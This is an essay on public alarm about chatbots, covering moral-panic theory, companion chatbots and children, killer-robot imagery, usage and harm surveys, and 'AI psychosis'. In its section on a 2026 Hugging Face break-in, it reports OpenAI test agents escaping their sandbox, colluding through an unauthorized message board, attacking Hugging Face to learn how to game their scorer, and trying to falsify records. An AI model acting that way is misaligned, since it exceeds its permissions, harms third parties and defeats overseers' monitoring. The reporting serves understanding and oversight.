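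Techdirt argues against liability for chatbot providers. California requires them to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and they may be sued if a user later comes to harm. In Techdirt's view, companies can't tell which conversations are risky, because even clinicians often can't predict who will attempt suicide. Their safest course is therefore to recite a crisis-line number at any sign of distress or end the conversation, and it expects some users to feel rejected and go somewhere with less oversight. Techdirt wants to shield companies that try to help, much as Section 230 shields websites.

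The incentive is plausible, and according to Techdirt, social media companies reacted to similar pressure by hiding discussion of suicide. But Miers, who also fears this outcome, acknowledges that new laws don't seem to have stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models so far. A commenter on her article raised a bigger problem with the shield, which is that Section 230 protects careless companies as well as careful ones. If OpenAI flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages without alerting anyone, as his family alleges, a shield that broad could protect it too.

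The critics also disagree about which remedy is wrong. Geist (2026), who opposes banning chatbots for children, uses the same California law to show that a state can regulate without a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law the same week he vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harm. He warned that the bill might amount to a total ban on minors' use of AI. Techdirt sees the law he signed as a product of panic, but his veto suggests he was still weighing the drawbacks of restrictions.

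### How well the criteria fit

Concern about chatbots is evident in the lawsuits, the television coverage, and the roughly 100 chatbot bills that JCOTS counted in state legislatures in 2026.

There is also plenty of hostility, but most of it is aimed at AI companies such as OpenAI, which are unusual targets for a moral panic. Cohen's example of an unsuitable enemy is the London police. Their failures after the racist murder of Stephen Lawrence in 1993 caused lasting outrage but, in his view, never quite a moral panic, because the police were too powerful to serve as folk devils and friendly newspapers defended them. OpenAI resembles the police more than the Mods, since it has money, lawyers and many satisfied customers. Adults who love their chatbots are more vulnerable, because they are few and easy to mock, but hardly anyone accuses them of endangering children.

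*On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) describes the pedophile as the target of a recurring panic. When a parent or campaigner calls a chatbot a predator, they cast a software product as a figure almost everyone already hates. Children also fit the role of victim especially well.

There is consensus on a narrow point, that children need protection. The conservative America First Policy Institute and California's Democratic governor both want safeguards for them, and the author who works with chatbot characters says that children should not use companions unsupervised. Beyond that, people disagree. Miers denies that suicide has a single cause, FIRE defends adults' freedom, and the companies have their own spokesmen. Garland argues that such organized opposition has made true moral panics rarer, and that many disputes now look more like culture wars, in which the accused can answer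 back. The argument over adults and their companions is already like that.

Volatility is the criterion the alarm has clearly not met so far. Garcia sued in 2024, and eight states sued OpenAI two years later, so concern has grown rather than faded. But it could still collapse, and nobody can be sure that a panic is short-lived until it ends. Critcher recounts that in the American panic over missing children, the murder of a boy in 1981 boosted a national campaign, and Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984. Attention declined only from 1985, as reporters attacked the campaign's inflated numbers.

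No one can judge whether the alarm is disproportionate without figures on how often chatbots harm people. In the meantime, *Moral Panics and Disproportionality* (Goode, 2008) suggests some possible signs of a panic: atrocity stories turn out to be false, people present rare outcomes as typical, reporters don't check the facts, the language becomes extreme, and activists attach their own causes to the issue.

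The results for chatbots are mixed. The best-known cases rest on saved conversations, whereas Garland says that the British scare over satanic child abuse seems to have had no factual basis. McLean's description of the worst cases as "relatively rare" is measured, but she goes on to treat them as signs of a threat to a whole generation's emotional development. Other writers are less careful. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported as fact that a chatbot had encouraged a 14-year-old to act on suicidal impulses, a claim that Character.AI denied and no jury decided. Idaho's talk of "civilisational collapse" is extreme, and the states did add the subject of rogue AI agents to lawsuits about children.

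These clues describe how people talk, which is weak evidence about the size of a danger, because people facing a real epidemic would also call it an epidemic.

### Disproportionate to what?

The main objection to the concept of moral panic is that a critic can't say a reaction is out of proportion without a measure of the harm that doesn't depend on the critic's own view of it. A critic who calls the reaction a panic without such a measure is assuming that it is disproportionate. Techdirt, for instance, calls the tragic cases "still somewhat rare" but gives no rate.

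A measure might not settle the argument either. Suppose researchers found that one child user in 10,000 received sexual messages from a chatbot. One person might think a national outcry over so few cases was excessive, while another might say that no company should have any, because they differ over how bad each case is. Garland accepts that researchers can establish the facts about a problem with reasonable objectivity, but doubts that they can settle the moral part.

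Philip Jenkins's experience shows how easily a skeptic can guess wrong. He had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown when he began a book to debunk fears about child sexual abuse material online. He expected to find little of it, but he found a great deal and ended up trying to raise the alarm himself.

Cohen calls the opposite mistake denial. In one form, interpretive denial, people admit that something happened but insist that it wasn't what others think. Garcia could reasonably call Freethink's reading of her son's messages interpretive denial. She would still have to show that the reading was wrong, because critics can misuse the word "denial" just as they can misuse "panic."

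Defenders of the moral panic concept reply that people can measure disproportion, at least in clear cases. Goode accuses two critics, Cornwell and Linders, of contradicting themselves about the LSD scare of the 1960s by saying both that nobody could compare the public's concern with the threat and that the concern was proportionate. He is right, but his point doesn't answer a critic who says only that nobody has yet done the measuring.

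Cohen's reply is stronger because he tests particular claims rather than the public mood as a whole. In his invented example, about 200 people a year apply for asylum on false grounds. A newspaper that says they are flooding the country is exaggerating, whatever its readers think about immigration. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* likewise recommends studying a problem and the claims about it together.

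This approach treats the alarm over chatbots as several claims of very different quality. Testers have shown that Character.AI produced sexual text for accounts registered to minors, so dismissing that as hysteria is a mistake. A claim that chatbots are driving large numbers of teenagers to suicide would need data on both chatbot use and deaths.

Such data can arrive late. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damages chromosomes, and newspapers spread it widely. The detailed refutation got far less attention and didn't appear until 1971, so a careful reader could have believed the claim in good faith for four years.

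### Whether to wait for proof

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist known for warning about smartphones and social media, thinks waiting is the bigger risk. In their introduction to McLean's essay, he and his colleague Zach Rausch write that parents, legislators and courts let social media companies "experiment on our kids" without age checks or legal restraints. Social media then became so much a part of children's lives that it is now very hard to remove or make less toxic. Haidt and Rausch write that "we must not make the same mistake again" with companion chatbots, which many of the same companies are building and which are still new enough to restrict.

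Goode and Ben-Yehuda judge whether concern is proportionate by comparing it with the harm a thing does. Haidt and Rausch instead compare it with the harm that might follow if nobody acts. An early warning will always look excessive by Goode and Ben-Yehuda's standard, because little harm has happened yet.

The argument depends on their account of social media, which other researchers dispute. The direct evidence on companions is also limited. McLean admits little research has been published on teenagers, and she relies partly on a four-week trial with 981 adults, in which heavier chatbot users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. The participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

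Acting early is sensible if the action does little harm when the fear proves wrong. A crisis protocol or a ban on sexual content for minors probably meets that condition. Banning children from companion chatbots altogether is harder to justify this way, because it also takes the product away from any child it was helping, and laws often stay in force after the fear that led to them has faded.

When Character.AI began a similar ban, removing teenagers' access to open-ended chats, young users filled forums with grief about losing the only "person" who listened, according to Psychiatric Times. Haidt could take their distress as proof of unhealthy dependence, and Miers as proof that they had lost real support. Researchers would have to track how those teenagers fared without the chats to find out which interpretation is closer to the truth.

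## The case that killer-robot stories mislead the public

Two groups criticize the horror narrative. AI ethics researchers say that stories about machines wiping out humanity distract from harms AI is already causing. People who fear such a catastrophe say the stories make a serious danger look silly. The two groups are not allies, though both want journalists to stop showing killer robots.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has complained about Terminator pictures in articles about its work. But when it published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, four researchers whose work the letter cited accused it of fearmongering.

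### The distraction claim

The four were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals and steered discussion toward imaginary "powerful digital minds." In the Distributed AI Research Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they blame the harms of AI on the people and corporations that deploy it.

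Others soon made similar complaints. After the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about AI that spring, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science." The journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." An essay in *Scientific American* listed harms AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages.

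The argument has four premises:

- The public, regulators and funders have limited attention for AI.
- Stories of catastrophe take up a large share of it.
- That share comes out of the attention that bias, surveillance and labor abuses would otherwise get.
- Those harms are happening now and get worse when people neglect them.

The claim that one kind of concern comes at the expense of the other is the easiest to doubt. In *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They add that the risks are connected, since a mental health crisis worsened by addictive algorithms would leave society less able to handle any other threat. Both have held senior posts at a Cambridge center that studies existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), so they are not neutral.

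Their objection works best against the claim about the public, since a newspaper reader can start worrying about extinction and still worry about biased hiring software. It works less well for legislatures and foundations, which have limited time and money. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the distraction as a diversion of talent and funding as well as attention.

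Some critics also suspect the motives of people who warn of catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) summarizes a post in which David Thorstad says technology companies talk about extinction to look safety-minded and so reduce the pressure to fix present harms. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called one such warning "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Evidence that a company has this motive does not show that its warnings distract anyone from present harms.

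If doom stories distract the public from bias, surveillance and job losses, people who read them should worry less about those harms than people who don't. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested this in experiments. Governments should also do less about everyday harms after taking up catastrophic risk, if it distracts regulators.

Doom stories might also be worth telling even if they distract people somewhat. Price and Connelly argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a life-threatening condition would be much worse than running the extra tests. This is a good reason to investigate whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't justify illustrating the story with a Terminator, because the picture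 gives readers no information about how likely the catastrophe is.

### The discredit claim

The journalist Kelsey Piper made the opposite complaint on a podcast in 2021. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her as saying that films about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. People who have such films in mind, she said, will naturally find the whole subject ridiculous. Her argument also has four premises:

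- Talk of an AI catastrophe makes people think of films like *The Terminator*.
- They find the plots of those films absurd.
- They dismiss the real risk for the same reason, without considering the arguments for it.
- The real risk lacks the features that make the films absurd, so the dismissal is a mistake.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) says that critics often attack film plots as if they were researchers' hypotheses, even though most of those researchers reject the idea of a robot uprising and worry about machines that are indifferent to people. This is his impression of a debate he took part in, and it doesn't show how the wider public reacts.

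The Future of Life Institute's complaint is the best known. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days of its work on AI risk, every article about that work "had a Terminator in it." The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the typical article, with a headline about the rise of the robots and a picture of an evil-looking one carrying a weapon. According to the institute, such articles combine three misconceptions:

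- **Consciousness:** a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything.
- **Evil:** a very capable machine could harm people without hating them, just as people who build a dam may flood an anthill.
- **Robots:** the machine would need only an internet connection, not a metal body.

The press could make even mild statements from the institute sound alarming. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called one of the institute's earlier open letters "remarkably even-handed" and attacked the headlines about it.

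People who dislike Terminator pictures can differ about how the pictures affect readers. The institute writes that "fear sells" and blames "scaremongering tabloids," which suggests that the pictures frighten people about the wrong thing, whereas Piper argues that they stop people from being frightened at all. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, objected to them because he thought they misrepresented AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*.

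Some evidence suggests that the pictures put certain readers off. In BBC News' *Why Terminator*, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson says she skips them as she would advertisements, and another professor assumes they are clickbait. Both are experts, though, and other readers may be more easily impressed.

skluug rejects the premise that the real risk is so unlike the films. In *The Terminator*, the military network Skynet doesn't hate people. It attacks them because it sees them as a threat, and in the sequel it fights back when its operators try to pull the plug. Researchers who worry about AI describe a similar danger, in which a machine removes whatever could stop it from reaching its goal. skluug also thinks that people find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it. If so, a campaigner who insists that the risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then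 describes machines exterminating humanity, will only confuse them. This is a sensible point about the plot, but skluug admits to having "zero relevant expertise" and gives no evidence about audiences.

### Believing the story too much or too little

The distraction claim implies that people believe the horror story too much, while the discredit claim implies that they believe it too little. Researchers could test both by giving two groups the same article about an AI catastrophe, one with a picture of the Terminator and one with a picture of an office. A third group would read about gardening. Everyone would then report how worried they are about an AI catastrophe and about biased hiring software.

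If the distraction claim is right, both groups that read about AI should worry more about catastrophe and less about bias than the group that read about gardening. If they worry about bias just as much, the claim fails, at least for a single article. If the discredit claim is right, people who saw the Terminator picture should take the catastrophe less seriously than people who saw the office picture. That claim fails if the picture makes no difference or makes the danger more believable.

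Both effects could also occur at once: the article might raise worry about catastrophe while the picture reduced it somewhat. Ethics researchers would then have a reason to welcome Terminator pictures, since readers who laugh at a catastrophe are less likely to be distracted by it. But a doom story still takes up front-page space even if every reader laughs, and it could push out a report on wage theft.

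### Fiction as practice for danger

Some people think frightening fiction is useful because it lets audiences rehearse a danger before they face it. Even Javorsky, who complains about the Terminator, says, "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine."

Asteroids are the most encouraging example. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who recalls that after a comet hit Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention just as asteroid preparedness was winning lasting support from both parties. But the real comet was also in the news, so the films may not have caused that support, and Ord doubts that other causes could repeat the success. The Seismic Foundation has since tested which messages about AI raise support for regulation.

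A story also has to resemble the danger to be a useful rehearsal for it. Viewers of a film about an asteroid learn that it helps to spot the asteroid early. Viewers of *The Terminator* mostly learn to flee a killer robot, which would be little help against the software that the Future of Life Institute worries about. As a remedy, the institute sponsors other stories, including through contests for hopeful visions of a future with AI. Those may help people decide what they want from the technology, but they offer less practice at noticing when it goes wrong.

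Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, advises against dismissing "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" out of hand, but also against letting them distract from more immediate concerns. It cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects existential dangers to develop slowly enough for people to see them coming and change course.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a real event resembled the films. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and it had loosened their usual safeguards for the test. The models ran as agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Some got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it "unprecedented."

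METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, then investigated with help from another research group, Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

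Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored the test. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the findings, also gives this as the most common reason for joining. In their reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they treated it as a way to help their "peers." The attack was also unnecessary. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers but assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, a check OpenAI had never turned on.

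These findings have limits. The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove nonpublic information. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

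The agents escaped, coordinated in secret and tried to falsify their own records, as machines in a film might, but their apparent motive was different. The investigators report no hatred of humanity, and Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Skynet was trying to save itself, whereas some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This looks much more like the indifference that Eden and the Future of Life Institute describe.

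The break-in weakens the simplest form of both complaints. People now have less reason to find the idea of an AI escaping and attacking someone absurd, so a film with that plot should do less to discredit a warning. It is also harder to contrast real harms with science fiction, as Mittelstadt and Wachter did. But ethics researchers can fairly point out that this was a present harm and followed from a company's decisions, as DAIR's statement says AI harms do. They can also say that wrongful arrests have done more damage to ordinary people. In July, Hugging Face reported only that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

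Brooks's prediction was only partly right. The break-in served as a warning without causing a catastrophe, but Hawkins (2026) notes in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* that OpenAI didn't realize at first that it had happened.

### How news outlets told it

The Associated Press went furthest in comparing the break-in to fiction. Its report, carried by ABC7 New York as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), begins by saying that the director of *The Terminator* did warn us. It explains that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July, and it likens the escape to the moment in *Jurassic Park* when the velociraptors learn to open a door. The agents had attacked more than a week earlier, so the name marks the day the news broke. The report later says that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand."

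Raw Story's *OpenAI unleashes 'nightmare scenario' with autonomous hack* (2026) used horror language in its headline, and Hawkins wrote that the agent "took it upon itself" to attack. Moon's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (2026) began more like an ordinary report on a security breach. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion a few days before, and OpenAI's models turned out to be "the culprit."

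*Scientific American* published two articles about OpenAI's Hugging Face hack on the same day. In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Claire Cameron (2026) wrote that the agent "ran amok." In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked experts whether it had. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said it hadn't: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals.

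METR's findings support Hobbhahn's view. The instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw, and the agents' reasoning shows they knew the attack was out of bounds. Still, Woodward's skepticism about the word "rogue" is useful because it directs attention back to the company. Other experts in the same article criticized OpenAI for poor monitoring and for failing to cut the test off from the internet. A reader who knows only that an agent "went rogue" has less reason to ask about the monitoring or the internet access.

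The early reports also got important details wrong, understandably, since METR didn't publish until late August. Stokel-Walker reported that the agent was trying to get the hidden answers to the test. Several outlets described one agent, but METR later counted about 700. A single escaped machine is a more familiar villain than hundreds of programs trying to cheat on a test, and readers who saw only the July stories may still picture a single machine.

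None of these reports used the films to make the danger look ridiculous. The Associated Press mentioned Skynet to show how serious the break-in was, the opposite of what Piper feared. Finding out whether readers took it seriously would require evidence about audiences rather than headlines.

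## How common the harms are and which ones the news reports

Critics who call the alarm a panic and parents who call it a warning are both making claims about how common the harms are. Checking those claims requires knowing how many people use chatbots in the way the frightening stories describe, and how many of those people come to harm. Researchers have measured use far better than harm, but published figures for companion use still range from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers, largely because the surveys count different things.

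### Who counts as a companion user

Most chatbot use is practical. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Searching for information is the most common purpose (42%), and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work. Only 10% use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. JCOTS gives a figure of 14% for companionship or emotional support, which equals the sum of those two shares. But that sum counts twice anyone who uses chatbots for both, so the true share must be between 10% and 14%.

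Pew's figures for teenagers are only slightly higher. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. Twelve percent had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation (Pew Research Center, 2026).

A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) had reported that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and that 52% used them at least a few times a month. Its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called this "mainstream teen behavior." The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want," according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The definition excluded homework helpers but included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them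 as companions, and it listed role-play with characters from a favorite show or game. A teenager who had asked ChatGPT to play a character just once could reasonably have said yes.

Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, was surprised by the result. He told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that some teenagers might have confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought the number of users was still large. More than one in ten of the companion users said they had turned to one for mental health advice or emotional support. That is somewhat over 7% of all teenagers, in the same range as Pew's 12%. The two surveys give similar estimates of how many teenagers confide in a chatbot, and the gap between them comes mainly from the other companion users Common Sense Media counted.

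Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used a much narrower definition of a companion. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and classified each product by how its maker markets it, so Character.AI counts as a companion and ChatGPT as an assistant, however a child uses them. It found that 78% of the children had used an assistant, 8% had used a companion, and 79% had used at least one of the two. eSafety estimates that about 2 million Australian children had used either kind, including about 200,000 who had used a companion.

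News stories can blur the distinction between companion bots and AI chatbots in general. The Sydney Morning Herald's *The AI Chatbots ‘Entrapping’ Australian Children Through Sexual Content* (2026) reported that almost 80% of Australian children and teenagers use "popular AI companion bots," about ten times the regulator's figure. Further down, the story correctly gave 79% as the share who had used "an AI chatbot or companion." It also said that a fifth of companion users used one daily, but that figure covered users of either product. The headline took its verb from the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, who said companion chatbots were "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds." Readers therefore saw predator language alongside a figure that made companion use seem far more common than it was.

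A broad definition similarly raises the count of companion users among adults. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), an Elon University survey of 4,031 American adults, counted anyone who used AI for emotional or social purposes, which came to 27%. But more than half of those users mostly used ChatGPT, and just 1% mostly used Character.AI. A fifth of the companion users had turned to AI out of loneliness (roughly 5% of all the adults surveyed) and 9% for romantic chat (roughly 2%). The 5% is close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

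| Survey | People surveyed | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults who use the internet | Using AI for emotional or social purposes | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Interacting with "AI companions," including ChatGPT used as one | 72% |
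| Herbert and colleagues | Australians aged 10 to 17 | Using a product marketed as a companion | 8% |

The right definition depends on the question. The 8% figure is the relevant one for estimating how many children a ban on companion apps would affect. It is a poor guide to how many children have personal conversations with a chatbot, because half of the Australian children who used assistants had used them for personal or social reasons. Those children make up about 39% of all the children surveyed, nearly five times the share who had used a companion. But the category is broad and includes asking about physical health as well as talking about feelings.

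### What children say has gone wrong

A fifth of the Australian children who had used either kind of chatbot reported chatbot behavior that Herbert and colleagues classed as potentially inappropriate or harmful. The most common complaint, from 13%, was that a chatbot had tried to control them in some way. Nine percent had seen hateful remarks about a group of people, 6% had received harmful advice, and 6% said a chatbot had been offensive or had bullied them. Among teenage users, 5% had seen sexual images or had a sexual chat.

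The last figure is the most relevant to the predator narrative. If Australian teenagers use chatbots at about the same rate as the whole sample, 5% of the users is roughly 60,000 teenagers, which is too many to dismiss as a few strange cases. But the figure covers anything that had ever happened to them, and it doesn't show whether the teenager or the chatbot started it. The survey also didn't distinguish one sexual reply from the months of escalating messages that the British mother described, and that difference matters a great deal in deciding whether "grooming" is the right word.

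An American survey that asked a vaguer question found a similar overall rate. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who had used chatbots, 17% said one had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of these children had told a trusted adult, and 53% had not. This supports the parents who argue that much of the harm stays hidden, because if most children keep quiet about upsetting replies, complaints, police reports and lawsuits will cover only some of what happens.

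Both surveys rely on what children were willing to report. The Australian researchers recruited children through their parents from a survey panel and warn that children may have hidden their use of companions. The survey also ended a few days before new Australian rules on harmful AI content took effect on 9 March 2026, so it may not describe what children see now.

The same children also reported benefits. In Australia, 85% of users said a chatbot had at some point made them feel good in some way, such as happy, smart or reassured, while 47% said one had made them feel bad, such as worried, confused or annoyed. American adults mostly notice little effect on their happiness. Pew reports its figures as shares of all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots. Among those who do, about 16% say chatbots help their happiness, 10% say they hurt it, and most of the rest say neither. About 12%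 say chatbots help their relationships, and 14% say they hurt them.

However, people can't easily tell how a chatbot has affected them, and surveys can't easily show it either. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Its report acknowledges that lonely children may be seeking support from AI, or that heavy use may be displacing healthier ways of coping. The trial of 981 adults that McLean cites has the same weakness. A stronger test would randomly assign similar teenagers to use a companion or do something else, and follow both groups for months. Researchers would find it hard to justify giving a troubled child a product they suspected was dangerous, so the people the lawsuits describe are the hardest to study this way.

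Sexual harm involving AI often has a human offender. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) describes an Adelaide University study of almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18. More than a quarter of cases where someone shared sexual images without consent involved AI. Boys were significantly more likely than girls to be targets when AI was involved, although girls suffered more online sexual victimization overall.

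In the same study, 18.7% of victims had told an AI about the abuse, while 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counselor, police officer or helpline. Stories that cast the chatbot as a dangerous stranger leave out children who tell a chatbot about a real abuser. Whether these disclosures are good news depends on how the chatbot replied and whether it led the child to someone who could help. The researchers want children to be able to report abuse through AI tools.

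### Turning OpenAI's percentages into people

The largest published numbers on severe distress come from OpenAI itself. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with the reality that other people share.) ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the arithmetic is short:

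- **Suicidal planning or intent:** 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week
- **Psychosis or mania:** 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

A headline writer could describe the same estimate as "fewer than two users in a thousand," which sounds reassuring, or as "more than a million people every week," which sounds like an emergency.

Both numbers estimate how many people seem to be in distress while they use ChatGPT. Many people think about suicide or have psychotic episodes without ever using a chatbot, and some people with these problems will be among ChatGPT's 800 million users. Neither estimate counts people harmed by ChatGPT, because neither shows how many of these users would have been well without it.

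Suppose that ChatGPT's replies make things worse for 1% of the 1.2 million people, or 12,000 a week, and persuade 2%, or 24,000, to seek help. If the percentages were reversed, ChatGPT would harm 24,000 people a week and help 12,000. OpenAI would publish the same 0.15% in both cases, because that figure is based on what users write, not on what happens to them afterwards.

Such conversations are also hard to detect accurately. OpenAI warned that they are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in every thousand would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million people, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. It could also miss people who hide their intentions or express them indirectly.

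Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 also wouldn't give a reliable yearly total, because the same people may be counted week after week.

Despite these uncertainties, the estimate shows that people in serious danger routinely talk to OpenAI's chatbot, so even a small rate of bad replies could affect thousands of people. It also gives context for the New York Times count of more than 50 crises, though neither figure measures how often a chatbot causes one.

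Predator stories describe another group, children who receive sexual messages. These children may show no sign of suicidal planning or psychosis, in which case neither estimate would include them.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Reporters often use the phrase "AI psychosis" for cases in which someone develops or acts on delusions after long conversations with a chatbot. Some psychiatric writers also use it. The phrase makes a psychotic episode that coincides with heavy chatbot use sound like a single condition. Jess Miers objected to it because it makes users look ill, and two philosophers object for reasons more to do with psychiatry.

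In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) first object that the label covers too much. They quote one academic definition that includes any "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. Under that definition, a person with an anxiety disorder who slept badly after a week of late-night chats would have AI psychosis, even with no trouble telling what is real. The cases they list under the label include the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, which became famous as suicides rather than as cases of delusion.

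Their second objection is that the subject of a delusion is a poor guide to the illness behind it. A person may be convinced that the neighbors are spying because of schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these may need different treatment. Psychiatrists have no separate diagnosis for delusions about neighbors. By the same reasoning, two patients who both believe that a chatbot is a god may have different illnesses. Other researchers sorted the cases in news reports into spiritual or messianic delusions, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic delusions. Nielsen and Osler reply that psychiatrists already know these kinds of delusions, and that only the chatbot is new.

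"AI-induced psychosis" is more precise but is a stronger claim, because it means that the chatbot caused the illness. Some people in these cases were already ill, and the chatbot may have made them worse or given an existing delusion a new subject. Nielsen and Osler describe the evidence as anecdotes, case reports and commentaries, which aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

Supporters of the label, by contrast, consider the condition new. One psychiatrist whom Nielsen and Osler cite calls AI-induced psychosis a new "complex clinical syndrome." Unlike a television, a chatbot may agree with a person's delusion for hours. Having a name for the condition may also prompt a doctor to ask about chatbots, or help a family recognize what is happening to a relative.

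Nielsen and Osler accept that last point. They propose the term "existential drift" for a gradual process in which a flattering chatbot seems to confirm a person's view of the world, so the person feels connected to shared reality while moving further into a private one. This needn't involve delusions or a diagnosis. Their account is philosophical and doesn't measure how often drift happens, but it could guide research better than the label does. Doctors could ask about chatbot use in every case of psychosis without assuming the chatbot caused it.

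The label probably helps journalists more than patients. Reporters can use it to group a murder, a suicide and a man's belief that he has found God in his phone into a single trend, and readers may then assume that someone has counted the cases.

### Which risks the news covers

Counting articles can show whether frightening chatbot stories dominate the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* covers articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported a negative impact of AI and to sort the impacts into seven categories of risk. They checked samples of the model's work against their own judgments.

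The least covered category was human-computer interaction (9.3% of articles), which includes unsafe reliance on AI and the loss of human control over decisions. It is the closest match to stories about people who depend on an AI companion. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles covered social, economic and environmental harms, 31.1% covered deliberate misuse, and 20.0% covered failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems. An article could appear in several categories.

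The mix of reported harms varied by country. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but only 25.1% of Israeli ones. Australian and British outlets gave more of their coverage to misuse than American outlets did. Britain also had the highest share for human-computer interaction, at just 10.8%.

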